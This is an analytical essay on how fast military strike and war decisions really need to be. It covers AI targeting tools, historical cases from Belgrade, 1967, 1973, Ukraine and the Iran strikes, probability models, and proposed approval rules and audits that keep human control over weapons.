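The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers want to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. Until the report comes out, outsiders must rely on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame onto the software, the staff cuts or another agency.

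### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Old data misled reviewers long before Maven existed. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate the building, that none of the databases for checking targets had the embassy's correct position, and that no one in the review process caught either mistake.

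The embassy had moved to its new site about three years earlier, so, as in Minab, lack of time was not the problem. An intelligence officer doubted the location and phoned colleagues before the strike, but nobody stopped it. The officer had good reason to object but no reliable way to do so. A rule that any doubt from an analyst suspends a strike on a fixed target until someone answers it would have delayed NATO's attack on one building by a day or two.

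### Twenty seconds in Gaza

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that commentators quickly compared Maven with Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new software had produced 100 in one day.

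In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, described a second system, Lavender, which marked people. Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officer mentioned earlier, who spent about 20 seconds on each target, was talking about targets on this list. Officers said they mostly used that time to check that the target was a man. They also said a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

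The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers weigh the expected harm to civilians before a strike. This could be consistent with the officers' account of what they did, because the military was describing what its rules require. Records of how long each approval took would help settle what happened in practice, but the military has not released any.

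Checking each of 37,000 names for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 39 reviewers working eight-hour days could do in two months. People are harder targets than buildings because they move, but according to the same officers, the military often waited for a listed man to return to his home at night before bombing it. An officer could have checked his name while he was still out.

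## Deciding to go to war under threat of surprise attack

Governments that go to war quickly often say they feared a surprise attack or had just suffered one. That explanation conflates three decisions that allow very different amounts of time.

- Returning fire: soldiers at a border post shoot back at whoever is shooting at them. Standing orders allow this, so nobody has to ask a minister.
- Mobilising: the government calls up reservists and moves forces to their wartime positions. This takes days and costs money, and a neighbour may mistake it for preparation to attack, but the government can still reverse it.
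- Starting or widening a war: the government bombs another country, or extends the fighting to new targets or new enemies. It cannot take this back.

Of the three decisions in a surprise attack, returning fire allows the least time, but people can authorize it years beforehand. For the other two, we need to look more closely at how governments used the time they had.

### Israel in May and June 1967

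Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert in mid-May 1967 and then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli ministers discussed military action on May 26 but reached no consensus and postponed the decision, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Minutes of an Extended Meeting of the Israeli Ministerial Committee*. Soon afterwards the cabinet gave diplomacy three more weeks, according to Jack May's briefing for BICOM, a British group that promotes understanding of Israel. On June 4, the government, which now included three new ministers, authorized the prime minister and defence minister to take the steps "necessary for the protection of Israel". The published decision, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Six-Day War*, named no date or target. Israel attacked the next morning.

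On 5 June 1967, Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Few attackers have gained more by striking first, and Israel kept that advantage through three weeks of debate because Egypt did not know when the attack would come. But Israel could not have waited indefinitely, because its reservists were away from their jobs and Egypt was strengthening its army in Sinai.

The American magazine Tablet, which published transcripts of the cabinet meetings, describes ministers who often listened to one another and managed to decide, "albeit slowly and through compromises". The cabinet could decide whether to go to war, but it was too slow to run one, and its role shrank once the fighting started.

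### The morning of October 6, 1973

Six years later, Israel had only hours of warning when the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, learned from a highly placed source that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. The times come from the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

| Time | Event | Time since the first call |
|---|---|---|
| 03:50 | A phone call wakes Prime Minister Golda Meir | |
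| 07:30 | She reaches her office and receives the full report | 3 h 40 min |
| 08:05 | She consults the defence minister, the chief of staff, the head of military intelligence and two other ministers | 4 h 15 min |
| 10:15 | She tells the US ambassador that Israel will not strike first | 6 h 25 min |
| 12:00 | The full government meets | 8 h 10 min |
| 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack, four hours earlier than expected | 10 h 10 min |

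At 08:05 the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for a large call-up of reservists and a first strike on Syria. He said a strike would give a "huge advantage and save many lives", according to Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted a smaller call-up and no strike. Meir approved the large call-up but rejected the strike, because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support and thought the world would blame Israel if it fired first.

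Half a dozen people with opposing views therefore considered a pre-emptive strike almost six hours before the attack. The full government had less influence because Meir had already given the Americans her promise by the time it met, and the sirens interrupted its debate.

The short warning hurt mobilisation far more. Israel relied on reservists and had planned on about two days' notice. If Meir had ordered the call-up during the first phone call, she would have gained roughly four hours. Yet intelligence about a coming war had arrived two to three weeks earlier, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014), and King Hussein of Jordan had come in secret to warn her. Israeli analysts still rated the probability of war as low. American analysts made a similar mistake. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office quotes an October 3 summary that called the Syrian and Egyptian preparations "coincidental".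 A call-up on October 4 would have given the reservists two days, far more time than a faster decision on October 6 could have gained.

### Ukraine before February 2022

Ukraine had months of warning before Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. American officials began warning of an invasion in the autumn of 2021, and in early December the press reported a US estimate that Russia might use up to 175,000 troops. In January, President Zelensky asked Western leaders not to create panic. Ukraine began calling up reservists on February 22 and ordered general mobilisation on the day of the invasion.

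Zelensky delayed the call-up because he doubted the warning and worried that acting early would hurt the economy and might give Moscow a pretext. Moving equipment was an easier decision because the units could have returned if Russia had not attacked. Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air-defence batteries shortly before the first missiles landed, which saved much of this equipment.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

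The countries that attacked Iran chose their own dates. When Israel struck in June 2025, it released an intelligence report to argue that Iran was approaching a "point of no return" in its ability to build nuclear weapons, according to analysts at two Washington research institutes (Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The danger was growing over weeks or months. Israel had reportedly built a secret base for attack drones inside Iran (Institute for the Study of War, 2025), so the preparations must have begun well before the final decision.

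General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a more exact timetable for February 2026 at a press briefing, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. US forces had been moving into the region for 30 days, and some of the planning had taken years. President Trump gave the final order at 15:38 Washington time on February 27, and the attack began nine hours and 37 minutes later, at 01:15 the next morning. The order included the words "No aborts." Trump could presumably still have changed his mind, but the instruction discouraged anyone else from raising doubts during those nine hours.

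The best argument for haste is the "trigger event" to which Caine tied the strike. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was due to attend a meeting of senior officials, and such a chance might not have come again for months. The meeting explains why the attack began that morning, but officials had a month to debate whether to attack if the chance arose.

### When striking first pays

Many theorists have argued that fear of surprise can cause wars. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarises an influential version of this argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that wars become more likely when attacking is easy and effective. The economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side may strike because it suspects the other is about to strike for the same reason.

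In a simple bargaining model, two countries dispute land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 15.

1. Country A expects 50 − 15 = 35 from a war, so it will accept any deal that gives it more than 35. Country B will let A have up to 65. Any split between 35 and 65 beats fighting.
2. Now suppose that striking first adds 5 to the attacker's expected share. A wants at least 40, and B will concede at most 60, so the range of possible deals narrows.
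3. If striking first adds 20, A wants at least 55 and B will concede at most 45. No deal satisfies both, and each has a reason to attack.

*Preemptive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, concludes that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to outweigh the costs of war, though smaller advantages can contribute to wars that have other causes.

The decision also depends on how likely the enemy is to attack. If a war costs a country L when the enemy strikes first and S when the country does, and peace costs nothing, striking first makes sense only when the probability of an enemy attack is higher than S / L. With costs of 100 and 70, the government should be more than 70% sure that the enemy will attack. Meir's source put the probability at 99%. By this rule, her refusal makes sense only if she expected the loss of American support to cancel almost all of Elazar's military gain.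 Waiting can also be valuable, because new information may change the probability a great deal, while the advantage of striking first may last for weeks, as it did in 1967.

Pre-emptive wars, which a country starts mainly because it expects an attack very soon, appear to have been rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack in 1967. One reason he gave is that governments fear the political consequences of looking like the aggressor, as Meir did.

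Fear of surprise might shape many crises that end without war, or wars that mainly have other causes, and his count would include neither. The three cases he does count are also debatable. Oren, in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, argues against historians who dispute the traditional account of Israel's motives in 1967, and scholars still argue about 1914. The rarity of such wars is also only somewhat reassuring, because one of the three killed millions of people.

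The count also depends on leaving out preventive wars, in which a country attacks because it expects its enemy to become stronger later. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that the primary issue in these wars is power, and the particular dispute is secondary. Pre-emptive and preventive wars together make up 19% to 33% of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, depending on the classification. Israel's 2025 attack looks preventive, and so do the reasons Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave in March 2026, which included Iran's nuclear work and growing missile stock. A preventive attacker has months in which several officials, or a parliament, could consider the evidence, even if it feels that time is running out.

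### Attacks on leaders

The attacks on Iran partly targeted the people who would order its response. The table compares the two attacks. The 2025 figures come from Rezaei and colleagues.

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the dead | The chief of staff and the heads of the Revolutionary Guards and their aerospace force | Khamenei, the chief of staff, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the defence minister |
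| First response | Over 100 drones after about 6 hours | Ballistic missiles after about 3 hours |
| First missile attack | Fewer than 100 missiles, after about 18 hours | Missiles at Israel and several Gulf states at once |
| Replacements | Most of the senior posts filled within about a day | A three-man council the next day, a new supreme leader after eight days |

Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Strikes Take Out Iran Supreme Leader's Top Generals* (2025) described the first set of killings as "paralyzing" Iran's military decision-making, but Rezaei and colleagues judged the disruption "temporary and limited". Two days before the attack, Iran had claimed to have a plan for an immediate counterstrike with hundreds of missiles. Israel also hit missile launchers and stockpiles, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 18-hour delay was due to the commanders' deaths.

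The 2026 attack killed higher-ranking leaders than in 2025, and Iran responded sooner. Iran Watch's *U.S. and Israel Go to War with Iran* lists among the dead the chief of staff and the Guards' commander whom Khamenei had appointed after the 2025 attack. Iran had already seen a month of American preparations. It also had a doctrine of "mosaic defence", which, according to Gulf News, spreads commanders and weapons across the country so that the rest can continue if one headquarters is lost. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) reports that Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, said units were acting on "general instructions" given in advance. Those instructions were advance authorization for much of Iran's armed forces.

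It kept the missile attacks going, but the government seems to have lost control of what the missiles hit. They struck Oman, which had been mediating in the nuclear talks, and Araghchi said this "was not our choice". On March 7 President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours and said the forces had been "leaderless and had to act independently", according to MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026). Michigan Public's *Iran's president defies U.S. demands while apologizing for strikes on neighbors* (2026) reports that attacks on Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates continued that morning. The Revolutionary Guards had answered only to Khamenei, so the president could not simply order them to stop.

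The Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) doubts the apology. The Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to Iran's government, says Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the Emirates on the first day, which looks more like a plan than scattered units improvising. That is a good point, and a president has an obvious interest in blaming dead commanders. Both accounts could be partly right. Planners may have put Gulf targets on their lists before the war, and after February 28 nobody with authority over the Guards could remove them.

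Killing leaders can also make it harder to end a war. In June 2025 analysts told The National (2025) that losing commanders who had favoured patience could lead to escalation. In April 2026 Araghchi announced that the Strait of Hormuz was completely open. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several commercial ships and declared the strait closed, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

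Faster decisions would not have protected the Iranian leaders who died in the opening attacks, because they could have acted sooner only by striking first on a suspicion. Simpler precautions might have saved some of them. In 2025 the head of the aerospace force and his senior staff died together at an emergency meeting at a base in Tehran after ignoring an order not to gather in one place, according to *Miscalculation, precautions ignored by Iran led to Israeli strikes' extensive toll* (2025), a press report reposted on a blog. In 2026 Khamenei and other officials were again attending meetings at one compound.

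Succession was easier to arrange. Long War Journal's *Israeli airstrikes eliminate senior Iranian military officials* (2025) reports that Khamenei replaced the aerospace commander with his longtime deputy within a day. A government can name deputies in peacetime and station them away from their superiors.

Delegated authority needs limits that still hold when nobody is there to enforce them. Local commanders could have permission to shoot down incoming weapons and fight forces that cross the border, but not to attack a country that has not attacked theirs. Retaliation abroad can wait for a successor, who may take over within hours, unless the attack also threatens command of nuclear forces.

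### What parliamentary approval takes

A parliament has to receive a proposal, gather its members, debate and vote, but it can do all this within days. The US Congress declared war on Japan the day after the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, and authorized force three days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. When the British government wanted to bomb Syria in August 2013, it recalled members of parliament from their summer break, and they voted the plan down two days later.

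US law nevertheless lets a president act first. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Nixon's veto. Under it, the president:

1. must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities;
2. must report to Congress within 48 hours if they go in without a declaration of war;
3. must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to leave safely.

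The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit makes more sense when an enemy attacks and Congress cannot meet than when the president chooses when to attack. US forces hit their 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, well inside the limit. Presidents have also read the law narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities" and continued it past 60 days.

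The more serious objection to voting first is that a public debate warns the enemy. Caine said that secrecy was essential to the attack on Iran. But a legislature can approve a war without fixing its date, as Congress did five months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller body can also meet in secret. In 1967 Israel's prime minister could declare the whole cabinet a security committee, and a minister who leaked its discussions risked serious penalties. Neither method guarantees a good decision. Congress approved the Iraq war based on false intelligence about Iraqi weapons.

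Germany's constitution provides for an attack that prevents parliament from acting. Declaring a "state of defence" normally takes a two-thirds vote. If an enemy is already attacking German territory and the responsible bodies cannot decide at once, the law treats the declaration as made when the attack began. The legislature approved this rule in peacetime, so no general has to claim the power during a crisis.

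### A small country facing a landing or a missile salvo

The case for deciding quickly is strongest for a country that could lose a war in a day. The United States can survive a first strike and respond weeks later, but a small state whose capital lies near the coast or the border may lose its airfields in ten minutes and its government by evening, with no chance to recover.

German ships entered the Oslo fjord before dawn on April 9, 1940. Colonel Birger Eriksen, the commander of the Oscarsborg fortress, opened fire without clear orders and sank the cruiser Blücher, which was carrying troops to seize the Norwegian capital. The delay allowed the king, the ministers and most of parliament to escape by train. Parliament met that day in two towns to the north and gave the government wide powers. Mobilisation went badly because ministers had ordered only a partial call-up and sent the notices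 by post. The fastest decision, to open fire, succeeded because an officer on the spot made it, while parliament needed only a few hours to act. After the war, Norway issued a standing directive requiring officers to resist an armed attack and mobilise without waiting for orders.

A modern landing leaves similar amounts of time. An invasion fleet crossing 130 km of sea at 37 km/h would take three and a half hours, including 36 minutes for the last 22 km, the usual width of territorial waters. Loading the ships takes days and is hard to hide from satellites, so the defending government can meet during the loading and authorize coastal batteries to fire on warships that cross a stated line. The ships are easiest to hit in port, which gives the defender a reason to attack before they sail. Doing so would start the war, perhaps over an exercise, but the government has days to decide while the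 ships load.

Missile attacks are harder to handle because a salvo from 300 km away lands in about four minutes, before any cabinet could decide how to respond. People therefore have to authorize sirens and interceptors beforehand. An automatic counterattack would only gain the use of launchers that the salvo was about to destroy, and a false alarm would also trigger it.

Moving the launchers protects them better. If 40 launchers stand at two known bases, a few dozen missiles might destroy them all. If they move among 200 hiding places that the enemy cannot watch, the enemy would have to fire at all 200 to be sure of destroying them, and 400 missiles would allow only two for each place. A brigade commander can order the move on a weak warning, because if the warning is false, the brigade loses only fuel and some sleep.

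Dispersing forces at each warning is hard to sustain through repeated alarms. Egypt in 1973 and Russia in 2022 both used military exercises to cover their preparations. A small country that disperses its launchers for every exercise by its neighbor wears out its crews and may eventually stop dispersing them. It also cannot keep its reservists away from work all year. Keeping part of the force dispersed at all times and rotating the crews reduces the strain, but requires more launchers and soldiers. A country that cannot afford them may have a real reason to decide on war within minutes, though even then the fastest safe order is to disperse its forces.

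## Matching the approval rule to the time available

Even a country that might have to fight within minutes can decide in advance who must approve which shots. Orders for a coastal battery, a warship or a drone-strike planning team can use one of four basic rules: weapons fire automatically within limits, they fire unless a person vetoes the shot, one person must approve, or several people must approve.

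### Choosing a rule

1. Estimate the slack for this kind of decision, using a cautious figure. If nine in ten rocket trucks stay put for at least four minutes after firing, plan for four minutes, even if the average is ten.
2. Estimate the harm of a mistaken shot, including the chance that it starts or widens a war.
3. Estimate the harm of waiting. Count only what this shot would prevent and a later one would not.
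4. Compare the slack with the time each kind of check needs, and choose the strictest rule that fits. If a mistake would do little harm, a looser rule saves people's attention for other decisions.

| Rule | Slack | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire within limits | Too short for any check | People can describe the target safely beforehand, and waiting could cost lives | A tank's defence against rockets |
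| Veto | At least 8 seconds, with someone already watching | Missing a threat would do more harm than a mistaken shot | Guns defending a base under closed airspace |
| One approver | 15 seconds to a few minutes | A mistake could kill bystanders or friendly crews | A howitzer firing from the edge of a village |
| Several approvers | More than about two minutes | A mistake could kill many people or widen the war, or a leader could misuse the order | A depot beside houses, or any strike across a border |

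When many targets arrive together and one officer can approve them as a group, as with a drone raid, the slack in the table applies to the whole group.

Choosing between a veto and an approval means deciding what the weapon does when nobody answers. Let q be the probability that the target is harmless, E the harm of shooting it, and D the harm that the shot would prevent if the target is hostile. Firing without an answer does less expected harm when

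(1 − q) × D > q × E, or equivalently q < D / (D + E)

If a cruise missile would kill ten people, but the crew might be looking at an airliner carrying 150, the battery should fire only if the chance of an airliner is below 10 / 160, or about 6%. If the only possible mistake is shooting down a fighter with a crew of two, the threshold rises to 10 / 12, or about 83%. Closing the airspace to civil flights therefore does more to justify a veto rule than a faster computer does. The law of war adds limits that this calculation leaves out, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to verify a target.

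### Several approvers answering at once

Approval by five people need not take five times as long as approval by one. Calling five officers in turn, at a minute each, takes five minutes, but sending all of them the request at once can bring their answers in one minute. Approval may take longer if any of them is asleep, on another call or out of contact.

Suppose each approver answers within a minute with a probability of 0.8, and that one person's failure to answer makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least three of five answer is the sum of the chances for exactly three, four and five:

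10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

The table compares this with other rules. The last three columns show what happens when jamming cuts each approver's chance of answering to 50%, when a network failure prevents all of them from answering in one case out of ten, and when an attack has killed one approver.

| Answers required | Each answers 80% of the time | Each answers 50% of the time | 80%, but the network fails in 1 case in 10 | 80%, with one approver dead |
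|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only approver | 80% | 50% | 72% | 0% |
| Two of three | 90% | 50% | 81% | 64% |
| All three | 51% | 13% | 46% | 0% |
| Three of five | 94% | 50% | 85% | 82% |
| All five | 33% | 3% | 29% | 0% |

The 94% figure assumes that whether one approver responds is independent of whether the others do. If all five rely on one network that fails 10% of the time, adding approvers cannot raise the figure above 90%. Approvers therefore need separate links, such as fibre for one and satellite for another. Heavy jamming can make a majority rule less reliable than a single approver. If each person answers only 30% of the time, at least three of five will answer only 16% of the time.

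An enemy who knows the rule may attack the approvers. If two of the five are killed, the other three must all answer, which has a 51% chance of happening. If a third is killed, approval becomes impossible. Deputies can fill in, as they do when a government loses its leaders. If every post has a deputy who also answers 80% of the time, someone answers for that post 96% of the time, and at least three of the five posts have someone answering more than 99.9% of the time.

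An approver who answers in time may refuse the strike or approve it by mistake. Suppose that approvers who answer would wrongly approve a bad strike three times in ten, so that a single approver has a 24% chance of letting it through within the minute. That chance falls to 9% if three of five approvers must agree, and to 1.4% if all three of three must agree. Requiring three of five therefore produces an answer more reliably than requiring three of three, but stops fewer bad strikes. These figures again assume that the approvers act independently, which is not true if they are all looking at the same mistaken report, as the superiors of USS Vincennes were.

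A leader who wants to misuse a weapon needs three accomplices under either rule. With five approvers, though, he can pick the three most compliant and ignore the other two. The approvers should therefore come from different organisations, and no single person should be able to appoint or dismiss all of them at short notice. When there are minutes to spare, the rule could also let any approver force a short pause, so that the others hear the objection before they decide.

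### Writing an advance authorization

For shorter deadlines, the same people can approve shots in advance. The authorization should be specific enough that a stranger could tell whether a given shot fell within it. Here is an example for guns that defend a fuel depot against drones.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Area | Within 5 km of the depot and below 500 m, in airspace closed to crewed aircraft |
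| Hours | 22:00 to 04:00 tonight |
| Target type | Aircraft with a wingspan under 3 m, heading for the depot |
| Number of shots | 40 |
| Expiry | 04:00, or earlier if the airspace reopens, a ceasefire begins or engineers change the software |
| Recall | Any one of the people who signed it, by radio or telephone with a code |
| Lost communications | The guns continue until the expiry time, then stop |

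The limit on shots caps the damage if the description is wrong. If one shot in a hundred hits something friendly, the chance of at least one such hit is 33% with 40 shots and about 10% with ten. But a limit that is too low leaves the depot undefended in the middle of a raid. When the guns reach the limit, they should therefore return to group approval, with an officer looking at the screen again, rather than switch off.

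An authorization should also lapse when the target no longer matches the description in it. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions don't settle whether the approval for the formation still covers single tanks found nearby. The brigade could settle this in advance by writing that the approval ends if the tanks spread over more than, say, 2 km.

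*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. An advance authorization could expire on the same grounds.

What a weapon should do when it loses communications depends on its task. Guns defending a depot should keep operating, because they protect a fixed site and an enemy could otherwise silence them with a jammer. A drone hunting for trucks should not keep hunting. For such cases, the 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft be unable, after losing communications, to attack targets that no operator had already selected.

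At least as many people should sign an advance authorization as would approve a single shot of the same kind if there were time. Otherwise it becomes a way to bypass some of them. The signatories should include the weapon's commander and somebody responsible for whatever the weapon might hit by mistake, which for air-defence guns means the officer who controls friendly flights. A lawyer should check the wording. If the area it covers touches a border or a city, a senior commander or minister should sign too.

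Several people should have to authorize the automatic mode, but one person should be able to recall the authorization. After a mistaken recall, someone has to approve firing on the next group of drones by hand, while a mistaken authorization may lead the system to shoot down a friendly crew. The recall should require a code, because an enemy could otherwise impersonate a signatory and turn the automatic mode off just before a raid.

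### Two-person rules and air-defence orders

Armed forces already use two systems that resemble these rules. One is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) describes it as a way to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon. Bases mark no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced this instruction, so the wording may have changed.

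The second person must be competent as well as present. Under the 2013 text, the U.S. Air Force required both team members to be certified under a personnel reliability programme, know the task's safety requirements, and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. An approver who sees only a target number and a "confirm" button would not meet the last requirement. Hardware can also enforce the rule, though the Iranian launcher that shot down Flight 752 had no lock that required two people. In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

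The Air Force also wrote its emergency exception narrowly. Staff could break the rule if there was an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon. The instruction excluded war-plan exercises, apparently because the Air Force expected someone to claim they were emergencies.

Air defence is a closer precedent for fast decisions. A senior officer, usually the theatre's air defence commander, holds the authority to engage and can delegate it to a region, a ship or a battery. That officer also sets a weapons control status, which determines how sure crews must be before firing.

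| Status | What crews may fire at | Closest approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | Advance authorization with a broad description |
| Weapons tight | Only what they have identified as hostile | Advance authorization with a narrow description |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a specific order | Approval of each shot |

The status can differ by type of target and by place. A battery might be on weapons free against ballistic missiles while on weapons hold against aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-01*, the US manual on countering air and missile threats, also defines engagement zones, blocks of airspace in which a particular kind of weapon is normally responsible for engaging threats. Commanders can thus loosen or tighten a whole theatre's approval rules with a short message. But the system relies on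 correct classification, so it would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, which the Patriot computer had classed as a missile.

The right of self-defence applies at all three levels, but under U.S. Air Force doctrine it may not extend to defending others, which commanders normally cover in separate instructions. A ship's crew may therefore need no permission to shoot at a missile heading for their own ship, but need it if the missile is heading for the tanker alongside. The crew needs to know which rule applies before entering the strait. The self-defence exception can also become very wide, since the Patriot crew who killed the Tornado's airmen believed they were defending themselves.

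### How approval rules wear away

People under pressure tend to drift towards the quickest procedure. If officers can skip a second signature by marking a strike "time-critical", they will mark more strikes this way. An army can spot this when the share of strikes marked time-critical rises while the kinds of target stay the same.

Emergency exceptions may also outlive the emergency. The Pentagon's directive sets no time limit on its "urgent military need" waiver. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that such waivers might explain why no weapon had needed to go through senior review by 2019. CSIS, writing before the 2023 revision, said instead that the three senior signatures were so hard to get that no part of the department had tried. If CSIS is right, a very demanding rule can end up applying to almost nothing, because people design their weapons and plans to avoid it.

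The Department of Homeland Security has the same problem outside the armed forces. Its revised AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and that the waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must consult relevant officials, record the reasons and stay within the law. Those records help only if somebody else reads them, whereas an expiry date would require the people who want the exception to come back and argue for it.

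Bundled approvals appear in the records as, for example, 40 approvals with the same time stamp. That is normal for a raid of 40 drones, which an officer can check as a group, but 40 buildings on a target list have no common feature to check. One may be a barracks and the next a school, so an officer who approves them all with one click has not checked each building.

Defensive modes can also end up being used for attack. The Department of Defense tells commanders not to use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the directive's exemptions without senior approval. It also requires officials to document, before development and again before fielding, that a weapon is intended for an exempt use. But this documentation doesn't control where commanders take the weapon. For example, a commander might send a column of armoured vehicles with automatic guns into a town. The guns may fire only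 at equipment that threatens the vehicles, but the commander has put the vehicles within range of everything in the town. A map of where the guns fired, and whether their targets were approaching or leaving, would show the shift from defence to attack.

### Comparing the time available with the time used

An army can look for all of these problems with one routine check. For each strike, the system records when the approver first saw the target and when they approved it. Afterwards, someone outside the unit estimates the slack and calculates what share the approver used.

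| Case | Slack | Time the approver used | Share used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 20 seconds | 12 seconds | 60% | The fast rule was right |
| Parked rocket truck | 40 minutes | 15 seconds | Under 1% | Someone treated a slow decision as urgent |
| Gun that moves soon after firing | 100 seconds | 150 seconds | 150% | Approval came too late, and an advance authorization might work better |

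Suppose a unit marks 200 strikes as time-critical in a month, and an auditor finds that 150 of them left more than ten minutes of slack. Those 150 could have had a second approver. The same audit can also give a unit a good case for looser rules if its approvals regularly arrive too late.

Hindsight could make the check unfair. The truck stayed for 40 minutes, but the officer could not have known that it would. Auditors should therefore use how long similar trucks usually stay, which the army can learn from its drone footage. They should also count any time the officer had spent following the target. Once officers know about the check, some will leave the picture open while they do something else. Planting wrong recommendations, as suggested earlier, would expose that.

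US law may soon require part of this record. According to the Arms Control Association, a bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would make the military keep the data and logic behind each target selection, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Auditors would still need a record of the times. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators have not finished the final version of the annual defence bill.

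International rules are further away. In September, the United States and Russia got a UN expert group to delete several requirements from its draft text on autonomous weapons, including one for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts") attributes this account to The Washington Post, which relied on unnamed participants in closed meetings. In November, a conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For now, armies that want such approval rules will have to adopt them on their own.

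### The case for control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks that approval at the moment of firing is the wrong place to look for control. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may carry explosives or a family. His argument runs as follows:

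1. Any rule for deciding about vans trades missed threats against dead civilians, and no rule removes both.
2. How to strike that balance is a question of policy. Commanders and political leaders should settle it beforehand, because tired soldiers under fire will each settle it differently.
3. If soldiers can use cues such as the van's route and timing, engineers can in principle build the same cues into a model.
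4. An operator who has a few seconds and no more information than the machine can't reliably correct it.
5. People should therefore set the system's limits in advance and, during operations, watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, without second-guessing single shots.

He also answers the objection that war is too varied for a model to learn. He asks why one stressed person would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data to handle.

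Much of this is right for decisions that allow only seconds, and an advance authorization is itself a form of control. But the fourth step depends on two conditions, and the van may not meet either. A van on a road is often in view for minutes, long enough for an officer to phone the unit that manned the last checkpoint, or ask a drone crew to look through the windscreen, and learn something the model didn't know. In a new situation, too, a person who doesn't understand what they are seeing can wait and find out, which is usually better than a guess by either a human or a machine. Engineers could design a system to hold its fire and ask in such cases, and Santoro might well accept that, but the system would then need a person to ask.

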